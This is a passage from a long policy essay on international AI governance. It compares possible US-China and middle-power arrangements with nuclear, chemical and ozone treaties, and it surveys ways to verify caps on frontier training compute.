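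The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain this as collusion between the superpowers. According to the review forum that Maddux introduced, they argue that Washington and Moscow worked together partly to share the burden of enforcement and partly to keep either from exploiting the other's restraint.

Suppose a state values the bomb at 4 points. One superpower threatens sanctions that would do it 6 points of harm, but the other, hoping to win its friendship, offers reactors and trade worth 3. The state would lose only 3 points overall, so it builds the bomb. If the second superpower offered nothing, the state would face the full 6-point loss and give up the bomb. Each superpower can make the other's threats work by not undercutting them, so neither has to spend more on coercion.

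The other worry was that one superpower would exploit the other's restraint. If the United States had kept West Germany from getting nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union let its own allies build them, American allies would have been weaker than Soviet ones and probably resentful. Coe and Vaynman trace the decision to collude to the trouble each superpower had with an ally. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966, and China broke with Moscow and tested a bomb in 1964.

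Two superpowers still can't coerce every state. In his contribution to the forum, the historian Hal Brands infers from the theory that collusion works only if most states comply willingly, under a "grand bargain", so that few need punishing. States are more willing to comply if they expect the great powers to stop their neighbours from getting the bomb too, because a government that believes its regional rival will never get one has much less need of its own. The treaty therefore combines enforcement with the kind of reassurance that institutionalists emphasise.

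Coe and Vaynman tested the theory against historical evidence. The reactions to some well-known weapons programmes give a rough sense of how it fares.

| Programme | What the great powers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **South Africa, 1977** | A Soviet satellite spotted a test site, Moscow told Washington, and both put pressure on South Africa | It held no test, but built bombs in secret and dismantled them around 1990 |
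| **Iraq, 1991** | The UN Security Council ordered it to disarm after the Gulf War, with American, Soviet and Chinese votes | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
| **North Korea, from 1993** | China abstained when the Security Council urged it to stay in the treaty, and the council imposed no sanctions until 2006 | It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| **Libya, 2003** | The United States and Britain negotiated with it directly | It gave up the programme |
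| **Iran, from 2005** | The United States, Russia and China voted for UN sanctions between 2006 and 2010, but Russia and China rejected their return in 2025 | It accepted limits in 2015, and expanded its programme after the United States left the agreement |

Joint pressure seems to have worked better than divided pressure, as the theory predicts, but the evidence is weak. Iraq had just lost a war, Libya yielded to two Western governments, and South Africa had not yet joined the treaty. The five famous cases also leave out states that never started a weapons program.

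The superpowers were also lenient when it suited them. Research by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, also reviewed in the forum, found that after Washington failed to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from getting the bomb, it pressed them to hide their weapons and not test them. Brands counts this as a partial success, but it left some states friendly to the enforcer with nuclear weapons.

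The historian Leopoldo Nuti objected more directly that Coe and Vaynman's theory gave too much weight to France and China and too little to the wider Cold War, especially Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany. In his view, the superpowers came to terms because the Soviet Union had gradually caught up in nuclear weapons and each could now destroy the other. He also thought both superpowers put their overall strategy ahead of non-proliferation when the two conflicted. Elisabeth Roehrlich, another historian in the forum, praised the article's use of history but suggested that scholars sometimes overstate how consistent American policy was.

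The two explanations differ on when rivals will cooperate on AI. If Nuti is right, a deal between the United States and China should become easier as Chinese models catch up and both governments accept that neither will win outright. If Coe and Vaynman are right, parity matters less than whether both governments suffer from AI systems they don't control, perhaps in the hands of an ally, a third country or a criminal group. Coe and Vaynman's condition looks closer to being met than Nuti's, because open models already let almost anyone run a capable system.

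The Non-Proliferation Treaty is in one respect too favorable a precedent for enforcement by two powers, because the superpowers' task was to restrain other countries while they kept their own weapons and went on building more. A joint American and Chinese effort to keep dangerous models away from third parties would be similar, but a cap on the two countries' own training would be much closer to arms control.

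### Rivals who limit themselves

Great powers have restrained themselves without a hegemon before. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia agreed to settle disputes by consulting one another, and France joined them in 1818. This arrangement, the Concert of Europe, had no headquarters or inspectors. When Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830, the five powers met in London, and a French army that had entered Belgium withdrew under pressure from the others. The five powers did not go to war with each other until the Crimean War, almost forty years after Napoleon's defeat.

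The Concert's members shared a fear of revolution and of another general war, and their cooperation often harmed smaller states. Austria, for example, crushed a constitutional government in Naples in 1821. It is also unclear whether the members were equals. The historian Paul Schroeder argued that the settlement rested mainly on the predominance of Britain and Russia, at opposite ends of the continent. If he was right, the Concert is better evidence for enforcement by two powers than by five.

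American and Soviet arms control is a closer match for a training cap, since each side limited weapons it wanted and feared that the other would cheat. The two governments agreed to restrict missile defences and freeze some missile numbers in 1972, to abolish a whole class of missiles in 1987, and to cut long-range weapons in 1991. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has around 12,000 today, though much of the decline is due to the end of the Cold War.

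No higher authority could punish the United States or the Soviet Union for breaching their missile-defence treaty, so each had to decide how to respond to the other. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The United States complained for years but kept to the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. The slow response did little harm because one radar could not change the military balance quickly, but a hidden AI training run of the same length might change it.

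These agreements ended when one side no longer wanted them. The United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002. It left the 1987 missile treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. China's growing arsenal contributed to the decline because it made Washington reluctant to accept limits that bound Russia but not China. A two-power agreement on AI could face the same problem if a third country's developers caught up.

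### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2026, President Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, at the White House in September and in Shenzhen in November. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported, citing China's commerce ministry, that the first formal AI talks under the two countries' trade consultations took place in September.

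*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and excluded chip export controls from the proposal. Xi's state visit followed within days. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed that the two countries would hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and open a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

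The two governments' statements match closely except in what they call the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term. But the Chinese text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still uses "AI". The difference is small, but shared rules would have to define what they cover. Berkowitz also notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

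In a speech on the 10th, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the November talks to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be useful and fairly low-risk, since a better test helps one side without weakening the other. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the two sides still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

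The main result the American side announced from Shenzhen was a promise about military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says the presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's position more generally, saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control.

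Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the military promise will work. An outsider watching a missile strike can't easily tell whether an officer weighed the decision or approved a machine's recommendation in two seconds, so each side has very little it can check about the other. The promise may still affect how each army writes its own rules.

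| Subject | What the two governments have announced | What they have not settled in public |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | An intention to share good practice | Any duty to run particular tests, or to hold back a model that fails |
| **Incidents** | A direct channel for alerts | What counts as an incident, who answers, and what follows |
| **Military use** | Human involvement in major military action | What involvement means, and how anyone would check it |
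| **Training frontier models** | Nothing | Any cap, inspections or penalties |
| **Chips** | No joint agreement | Whether restraint by China would bring any relief from export controls |

Neither government appears to have announced a working channel or an exchange of tests as of early December. They will have another opportunity in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne.

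Chips remain the most obvious obstacle. AsiaOne reports that on 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists export controls among the disputes the two leaders left open. Keeping the subject out of the incident talks was probably sensible, since a warning system shouldn't have to wait for a trade settlement. Talks on a training cap could not avoid it, because China would want something in return and chips are what it most obviously lacks.

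Bessent sees no conflict between the military promise and the race for better models. In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories must stay ahead because that is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. His position is coherent but very different from collusion. Under an arrangement like the one Coe and Vaynman describe, Washington would ask Beijing to stop such models from spreading and offer to control American ones in the same way.

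Collusion would also require a common position towards everyone else. In 1967 the superpowers presented identical drafts to other governments. In September 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, though he also welcomed talks with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two most capable states therefore agree that they should talk to each other, but not on whether there should be rules for other states to join.

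In the Stone model's terms, the coordination that exists so far is narrow and shallow. It could lead to deeper coordination, since reciprocity can sustain a promise like an incident channel, and officials who use the channel might learn whether the other side's warnings are honest. The two countries do not yet have a mechanism, separately or jointly, for making anyone comply.

### A coalition of middle powers

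Some people have proposed that "middle powers" such as Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Germany should organise without waiting for the United States and China. These countries are rich and technically advanced, but none can compete with either superpower on its own. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued at Davos in January 2026 that such countries should act together, because otherwise they could end up choosing between dominant states and giant technology companies in areas including AI.

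Middle powers could pay for the cheaper shared goods, such as safety research and tests for dangerous abilities. But they have few frontier developers, so a cap that covered only their own companies would achieve very little. They would have to influence the superpowers to restrain AI development.

Their strongest leverage is in the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and the German company Zeiss makes the optics for those machines. Japanese companies supply much of the light-sensitive material that chipmakers use. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and factories in Taiwan make many of the chips themselves. A manufacturer needs all of these, so several countries could each interrupt production for both American and Chinese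 customers.

That power would be much harder to use than to hold. Part of ASML's light source comes from California, so Washington could interrupt production too. Most of these countries also depend on American protection. The Netherlands and Japan have restricted sales of chipmaking machines since 2023, but alongside the United States and against China. Threatening to cut off American companies would put their alliances at risk, and threatening to cut off only Chinese companies would add little to what Washington already does.

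A halt in new supplies would also take effect slowly, because chips already in data centres would keep working. It would limit the growth of computing power over the following years but would not stop a training run next month. A country that stopped selling machines or memory would lose the income at once, while the safety benefits would go to everyone. The coalition would therefore face Olson's problem too, since each member would prefer that another member's company give up its sales.

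Middle powers have a mixed record of making rules without the strongest states. Canada led the campaign for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia. A coalition can set a standard for countries that want one, but its members may drop it if they feel threatened by a state that never accepted it.

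The origins of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggest a more modest strategy. The superpowers wanted other countries to sign, West Germany above all, and those countries bargained for promises of civilian nuclear technology and disarmament negotiations, and for an initial term of 25 years instead of an indefinite one. The United States now needs Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese help to make its chip controls work. In return, those governments could ask for concessions such as access to incident warnings, a say in how laboratories test frontier models, or limits on American developers that match those Washington wants on Chinese ones. They would be more likely to get the first two than the third.

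## Checking that others keep the rules

One body can detect breaches of an AI agreement and another can punish them. Early detection reduces the gains from cheating, whether the penalty comes from a hegemon, a small group or the injured party. An inspectorate needs instruments, trained staff and access, but it doesn't need military force. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites but can do little about a serious violation except report it to the UN Security Council.

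Access is the difficult part of checking compliance, because a state has to grant it. The treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons handled access in very different ways.

### Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

The IAEA works much like an auditor. A state declares its uranium and plutonium. At each plant, inspectors take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they measure. They use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. The agency aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, and to do so within a month if the plutonium is nearly ready for use in a weapon.

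This method is less reliable at large plants. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1 per cent, the annual figures could be off by 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, even if nobody has taken anything. Inspectors therefore check the books more often and also watch the process.

Accounting also covers only what a state declares. Inspectors visited Iraq's declared material about twice a year in the 1980s and found it in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers uncovered a secret uranium enrichment programme that employed thousands of people. Part of the programme was at the site their colleagues had been visiting.

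The agency responded by testing dust for traces of undeclared work and making more use of satellite images and intelligence from member states. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, under which states report more of their nuclear industry and open more places to inspectors, sometimes at 24 hours' notice. More than 140 states have accepted it, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. The newer methods can expose likely violations. In 1992, samples from North Korea suggested that it had produced plutonium more often than it admitted. The agency asked to see two more sites, and North Korea refused. The agency reported this to the Security Council, as it was meant to, but North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

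The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its weapons programme, hiding much of it in a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. A defector described the programme to British intelligence in 1989, but the cause of the outbreak wasn't settled until 1992, 13 years after the deaths, when President Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

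Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) mentions disputes over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls, and thinks the technology made them harder to resolve because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also covers a large civilian industry, but it has inspectors. Members declare their weapons and relevant factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks them. During some inspections, the host may cover equipment that would reveal unrelated secrets. Inspectors have verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, including all declared stocks of the United States and Russia. A member can also demand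 a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but apparently none ever has.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, all of which had left the country by mid-2014. But inspectors found traces of agents that Syria had not declared, and in 2017 its air force used sarin again. A joint UN and OPCW team blamed the government, and Russia blocked the renewal of the team's mandate. OPCW members then voted to let the organisation's own staff name those responsible for attacks. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, which was a mild penalty for chemical attacks on civilians. The only military response came from the United States, joined in 2018 by Britain and France.

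The inspectors therefore needed an American threat to get into Syria and couldn't stop the attacks, but they could establish what had happened. After the mistaken American claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003, many governments would probably not have accepted an American account alone.

### What an inspection gives away

A state that follows the rules may still refuse inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this by a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspection thorough enough to expose cheating may also show a rival where to attack.

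In one model, a state could arm in secret and another wants to prevent this. For a deal to hold, monitoring must make discovery likely enough that secret arming isn't worthwhile. It must also reveal little enough else that the monitoring state would rather keep the deal than attack or build up its own forces.

In slightly simplified notation, monitoring is transparent enough when

d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλG − k.

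Here d is the discount factor from the earlier examples, λ is the chance that secret work succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects it if it hasn't succeeded yet. The work costs k, and a cheat ends up G points better off if the work succeeds than if it is caught and punished. S is what the two sides save by having a deal, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

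Suppose a war would destroy 10 points and leave the monitoring state with 70 and the other state with 20. If the other state armed successfully, it would have 80. S is then 10 and G is 60. If d is 0.9, k is 1 and secret work has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the chance of detection must be at least 43 per cent. If the chance of success rises to 15 per cent, the chance of detection must be at least 75 per cent.

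The security requirement limits how much inspections can raise the monitoring state's value from attacking. With the original numbers, that value can rise from 70 points to about 75 before the state would rather attack than keep the deal. When secret work succeeds faster, the limit drops to about 72, because the inspected state needs a larger reward to keep it from expelling the inspectors and arming openly. A fast-moving technology therefore needs closer inspection, even though the deal can withstand a smaller increase in the value of attacking.

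Whether a deal is possible depends on how much each inspection reveals. Suppose that spies and satellites alone have a 20 per cent chance of detecting cheating, and inspections would raise it to 50 per cent. The deal works if the information revealed makes an attack worth 3 points more. At 9 points, the inspections are too dangerous to allow, and inspections limited enough to be safe would detect too little cheating.

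Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst for weapons that are small, quick to build and similar to civilian goods, or that are kept near other secrets. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could count the hulls. They couldn't agree to limit armies or air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so France wanted inspections, but Britain feared inspectors would see how few supplies it had.

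Iraq in the 1990s failed both requirements. It had hidden so much before that only very intrusive inspections would have convinced the United States. But those inspections had to include Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office in charge of his personal security, while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to these places, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

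Careful design can sometimes reduce how much an inspection reveals. In talks on medium-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive plants. The 1987 treaty used narrower inspections, including a sensor at one factory's exit that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

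These cases support the theory, though a government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons can also use secrecy as an excuse. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so even a partial explanation of them would matter.

The trade-off also gives states a reason to prefer an international inspectorate to each other's officials. The inspectorate could in principle visit everything and report only whether the state was complying, but both sides have to believe that it will keep everything else it learns secret. A dominant state can damage the institution it relies on for monitoring, as the CIA's penetration of UN inspection teams in Iraq shows.

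A state that monitors others may also hide what it finds. In *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson model an enforcer that discovers a breach while a third state is unsure whether one has occurred. The third state would copy the violator if it knew. The enforcer publicises the breach if it expects the violator to back down. Otherwise it may keep quiet, since exposure would produce two violators instead of one. They compare this enforcer with a monitor such as the IAEA, which in their model cannot choose to conceal a breach.

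Suppose the United States learned that a company in an allied country had exceeded a training cap. It might raise the matter privately with the ally so that China couldn't use the breach as an excuse to exceed the cap too. That could be the right decision in a single case, but once other states expect the United States to keep some breaches quiet, they can't treat its silence as evidence of compliance. An independent body's silence is better evidence if the body has enough information, but much of that information may depend on intelligence from governments that are also tempted to keep breaches quiet.

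### What anyone could check about AI in 2026

AI chips are easier to count than germs. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the checking into tracking new chips, finding existing ones and monitoring what known chips do. A GPU is the type of chip that trains most AI models. They think that tracking new chips is feasible because so few factories can make them, and that finding hidden chips will be the first task to fail.

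Using public sources, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, though its catalogue of individual data centres covers only 15 per cent of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would reduce the number of untraced chips to roughly a million. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because its cooling equipment looks unusual on such a small building. Smaller sites are harder to spot, since one with 1,000 chips has cooling like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

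The figure of 10,000 chips comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies can probably detect smaller sites. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

How much this matters depends on the training limit. Four of the eight proposals they reviewed set a strict one, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. The table shows roughly how long a hidden site would take to reach three of these limits if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak.

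| Hidden site | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000 chips** | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| **10,000 chips** | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| **100,000 chips** | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

If training runs are capped at 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors have time to find all but the largest hidden sites before a run exceeds the cap. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is close to unenforceable against a state that has hidden a few thousand chips, because the run could finish before anyone had studied the satellite pictures.

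Satellite images also don't show what a known data centre is being used for. A battleship is easy to recognise while it is being built, but the same chips can train a forbidden model or serve ordinary customers. Satellites alone might therefore be enough to check a limit on building data centres, but checking a limit on training requires help from the people who run the data centres.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways of checking or controlling chips by how ready they are for use. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Software has identified AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Inspectors could check a declared training run more closely if the developer saved copies of the model at intervals.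 They would repeat randomly chosen stretches of the run to see whether they got the same result. This method still needs basic research, partly because the developer doesn't want inspectors to leave with a copy of the model.

A chip's location is easier to check. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within one millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as new but not invasive, and physical inspection as established but invasive.

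The most ambitious idea is to build guarantees into the hardware. A second processor would sit beside the AI chip in a sealed case and erase its secret keys if anyone broke in. It could count the chip's operations, prove that a run had stayed under a limit, or enforce that limit. A rival would suspect a hidden weakness in a processor designed by the other side. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. An international body would also test random samples from the factory. If it tested one device in a thousand and 1,000 devices had been doctored, it would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one of them.

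Ansari collected estimates that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread through the world's data centres. If work started now, the chips would be in place there between about 2032 and 2034.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Satellite images and power records** | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites, and what any site is running | Usable now |
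| **Chip registry and location checks** | Chips that leave their declared place | Chips that never entered the registry, and what registered chips are doing | Possible soon |
| **Cloud records and software that recognises training** | Large runs at companies that cooperate | Private data centres, and runs that someone has disguised or split up | Usable now with cooperation |
| **Training records that inspectors can replay** | False claims about a declared run | Runs on hidden chips | Needs research |
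| **Guarantees built into chips** | Computing beyond a limit, which they might also block | Older chips, and perhaps tampering by a capable state | Needs years of research |
| **On-site inspection** | Undeclared chips and false records at a known site | Unknown sites, and activity between visits | Usable now |

None of these methods measures what a model can do. Better algorithms let developers train a more capable model under the same cap, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that monitoring declared chips can't rule out such progress in small secret data centres. A developer can also use little compute to improve an existing model, or train a small model to imitate a large one. A stolen or published model needs no further training run, so inspectors who discover a forbidden run after the resulting model has spread are too late to contain it.

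Closer checks bring back the problem of espionage. Daley warns that monitoring a training run could show a rival how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, which sites do military work, and how its best laboratory organises training. A rival could also store harmless-looking records and learn more from them later with better AI. Governments may respond by sharing less, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads critics at home to demand more intrusive checks.

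How much doubt about compliance to accept is a political decision. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven, but neither based its number on seismology. They failed to agree, and that year's treaty did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

Daley suggests that the United States and China start by agreeing to declare large training runs in advance, which seems more achievable than capping them. Any monitoring system should also let the inspected side see exactly what information leaves the building, though Daley admits that nobody knows whether such a system could withstand a determined government.

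### A nuclear-style inspectorate for AI

In 2023, the leaders of OpenAI proposed that the most capable AI systems would eventually need something like the IAEA. This has become one of the most common proposals in the field and has drawn many objections. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy say that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, develops quickly and unpredictably, and is largely in private hands. Governments also disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it shows what is unlikely to work. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, seeing it as a way to preserve the American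 lead.

Large training runs are easier to detect than algorithms because they need a great deal of equipment and electricity. Private ownership needn't prevent inspection, since the OPCW inspects private chemical plants. A more serious problem is that an AI inspectorate would have to begin with the United States and China. The IAEA, by contrast, mainly checks countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection.

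The OPCW is a better model in this respect, because it applies the same rules to powerful and weak members. But the United States and Russia agreed to let it watch them destroy weapons they had decided they could do without. Neither the United States nor China thinks it can do without frontier AI. An inspectorate could help them keep an agreement only if both already wanted one.

Outside checks may come sooner inside the companies. More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September after several technology executives called for outside evaluators to work within AI companies. The signatories want evaluators to control what they publish, and they want no company to own evaluators or tie their pay to their findings. According to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026),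 key companies have committed to giving evaluators access to their operations. Such evaluators could see what satellites cannot, such as how a company handles a dangerous test result, but a foreign government would still have to decide whether to believe them.

### The network of AI safety institutes

Governments have set up one international body for testing AI, but it isn't an inspectorate. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 and later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are institutes or offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

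The network has run three joint tests to find out how to test models consistently. In the latest (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*), nine members, not including the United States, examined whether AI agents would leak private information, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The tests of leaks and fraud covered nine languages, and the report identifies the models only by letters. Such exercises are useful groundwork because a rule requiring tests achieves little if two laboratories get different results from the same model.

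In July 2026 the network finished its first guide to good practice, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute. The guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers tests that a computer can mark. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. Members plan to work on AI agents next. The guide advises evaluators but does not oblige any company to give them access.

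Technical work of this kind can still prepare the way for a treaty. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the system for verifying the 1996 nuclear test ban. Soviet and American scientists both belonged to that group, but China doesn't belong to the AI network. NIST, the US standards agency, states in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that one American aim in taking part is to "counter authoritarian influence".

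## Penalties imposed by shutting cheats out of markets

An inspector's report deters nobody unless cheating brings a penalty. The members of an agreement can impose one together, without force, by refusing to trade with states that break the agreement or stay outside it. They can close their markets to those states' goods or stop selling them something they need. Each member's customs and licensing officials enforce the restrictions, so no single member has to be strong enough to coerce the rest. Outsiders would still benefit from a lower risk of disaster, but members can withhold trade from them.

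### When exclusion works

Suppose ten countries of equal size trade with one another, and each trading relationship is worth 1 point a year to each partner. Keeping an agreement costs each member 2 points, and members trade only with other members. The table shows what a country gets from trade, minus any cost of membership.

| Other countries already in | If it joins | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|
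| **0** | −2 | 9 |
| **3** | 1 | 6 |
| **5** | 3 | 4 |
| **6** | 4 | 3 |
| **9** | 7 | 0 |

No country wants to join first, but joining is the better choice once six others have joined, and the last outsider would lose all its trade. Negotiators can solve this by writing a treaty that takes effect only after enough countries have ratified it. If all ten countries join, each has 7 points instead of the original 9, so the agreement is worthwhile only if its shared benefit is worth more than 2 points to each.

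Members also have to carry out the threat. In a group of six, each member gives up trade with four outsiders, but in a group of nine, with only one. A larger group therefore does more harm to those it excludes, while each member gives up less trade. But any member would still gain by secretly trading with an outsider while the others kept up the ban.

This kind of penalty can work on the strongest state in the system. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes how the United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002. The World Trade Organization ruled against the tariffs and allowed the European Union to retaliate. The EU planned tariffs on politically sensitive products such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that had decided the previous presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the European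 ones were due to start. Few other economies could have made this threat. The United States had also kept its tariffs for 21 months by then, and Barrett thinks the long delay before retaliation probably encouraged it to break the rules.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is the best-known treaty with a market-access penalty. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and air conditioners, destroy ozone, and less ozone means more skin cancer. A CFC molecule does the same damage wherever someone releases it, so every country had a reason to let others give up the chemicals first.

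The original treaty required rich members to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments turned this into a complete phase-out by 1996. The treaty could take effect only after at least eleven countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Under Article 4, each member had to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-members from 1 January 1990, a year after the treaty took effect. Later bans covered exports to non-members and products containing CFCs.

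A country outside the treaty could avoid the restrictions by submitting data showing that it kept to the limits. The penalty therefore depended on what a country did, unlike most of the American chip controls. According to Duncan Brack, who studied the trade rules, the negotiators later disagreed about the main purpose of the rules. Some had wanted to get as many countries as possible to join, while others had mainly wanted to stop CFC factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. If factories would otherwise move, members have a selfish reason to enforce the ban, which makes the threat easier to believe.

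The trade rules alone were not enough to persuade China and India, the largest poor countries, to join. Both made their own CFCs and expected hundreds of millions of people to buy refrigerators. They held out until the rich members agreed in 1990 to set up a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since spent more than $4 billion. Poorer members also got ten extra years to comply.

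The fund gave poorer countries some leverage in return, because the 1990 amendment recognised that their ability to comply would depend on receiving the money. Their recourse against a rich country that didn't pay was less clear. Duval, writing in the *Virginia Environmental Law Journal*, asked whether failing to pay even counted as a breach.

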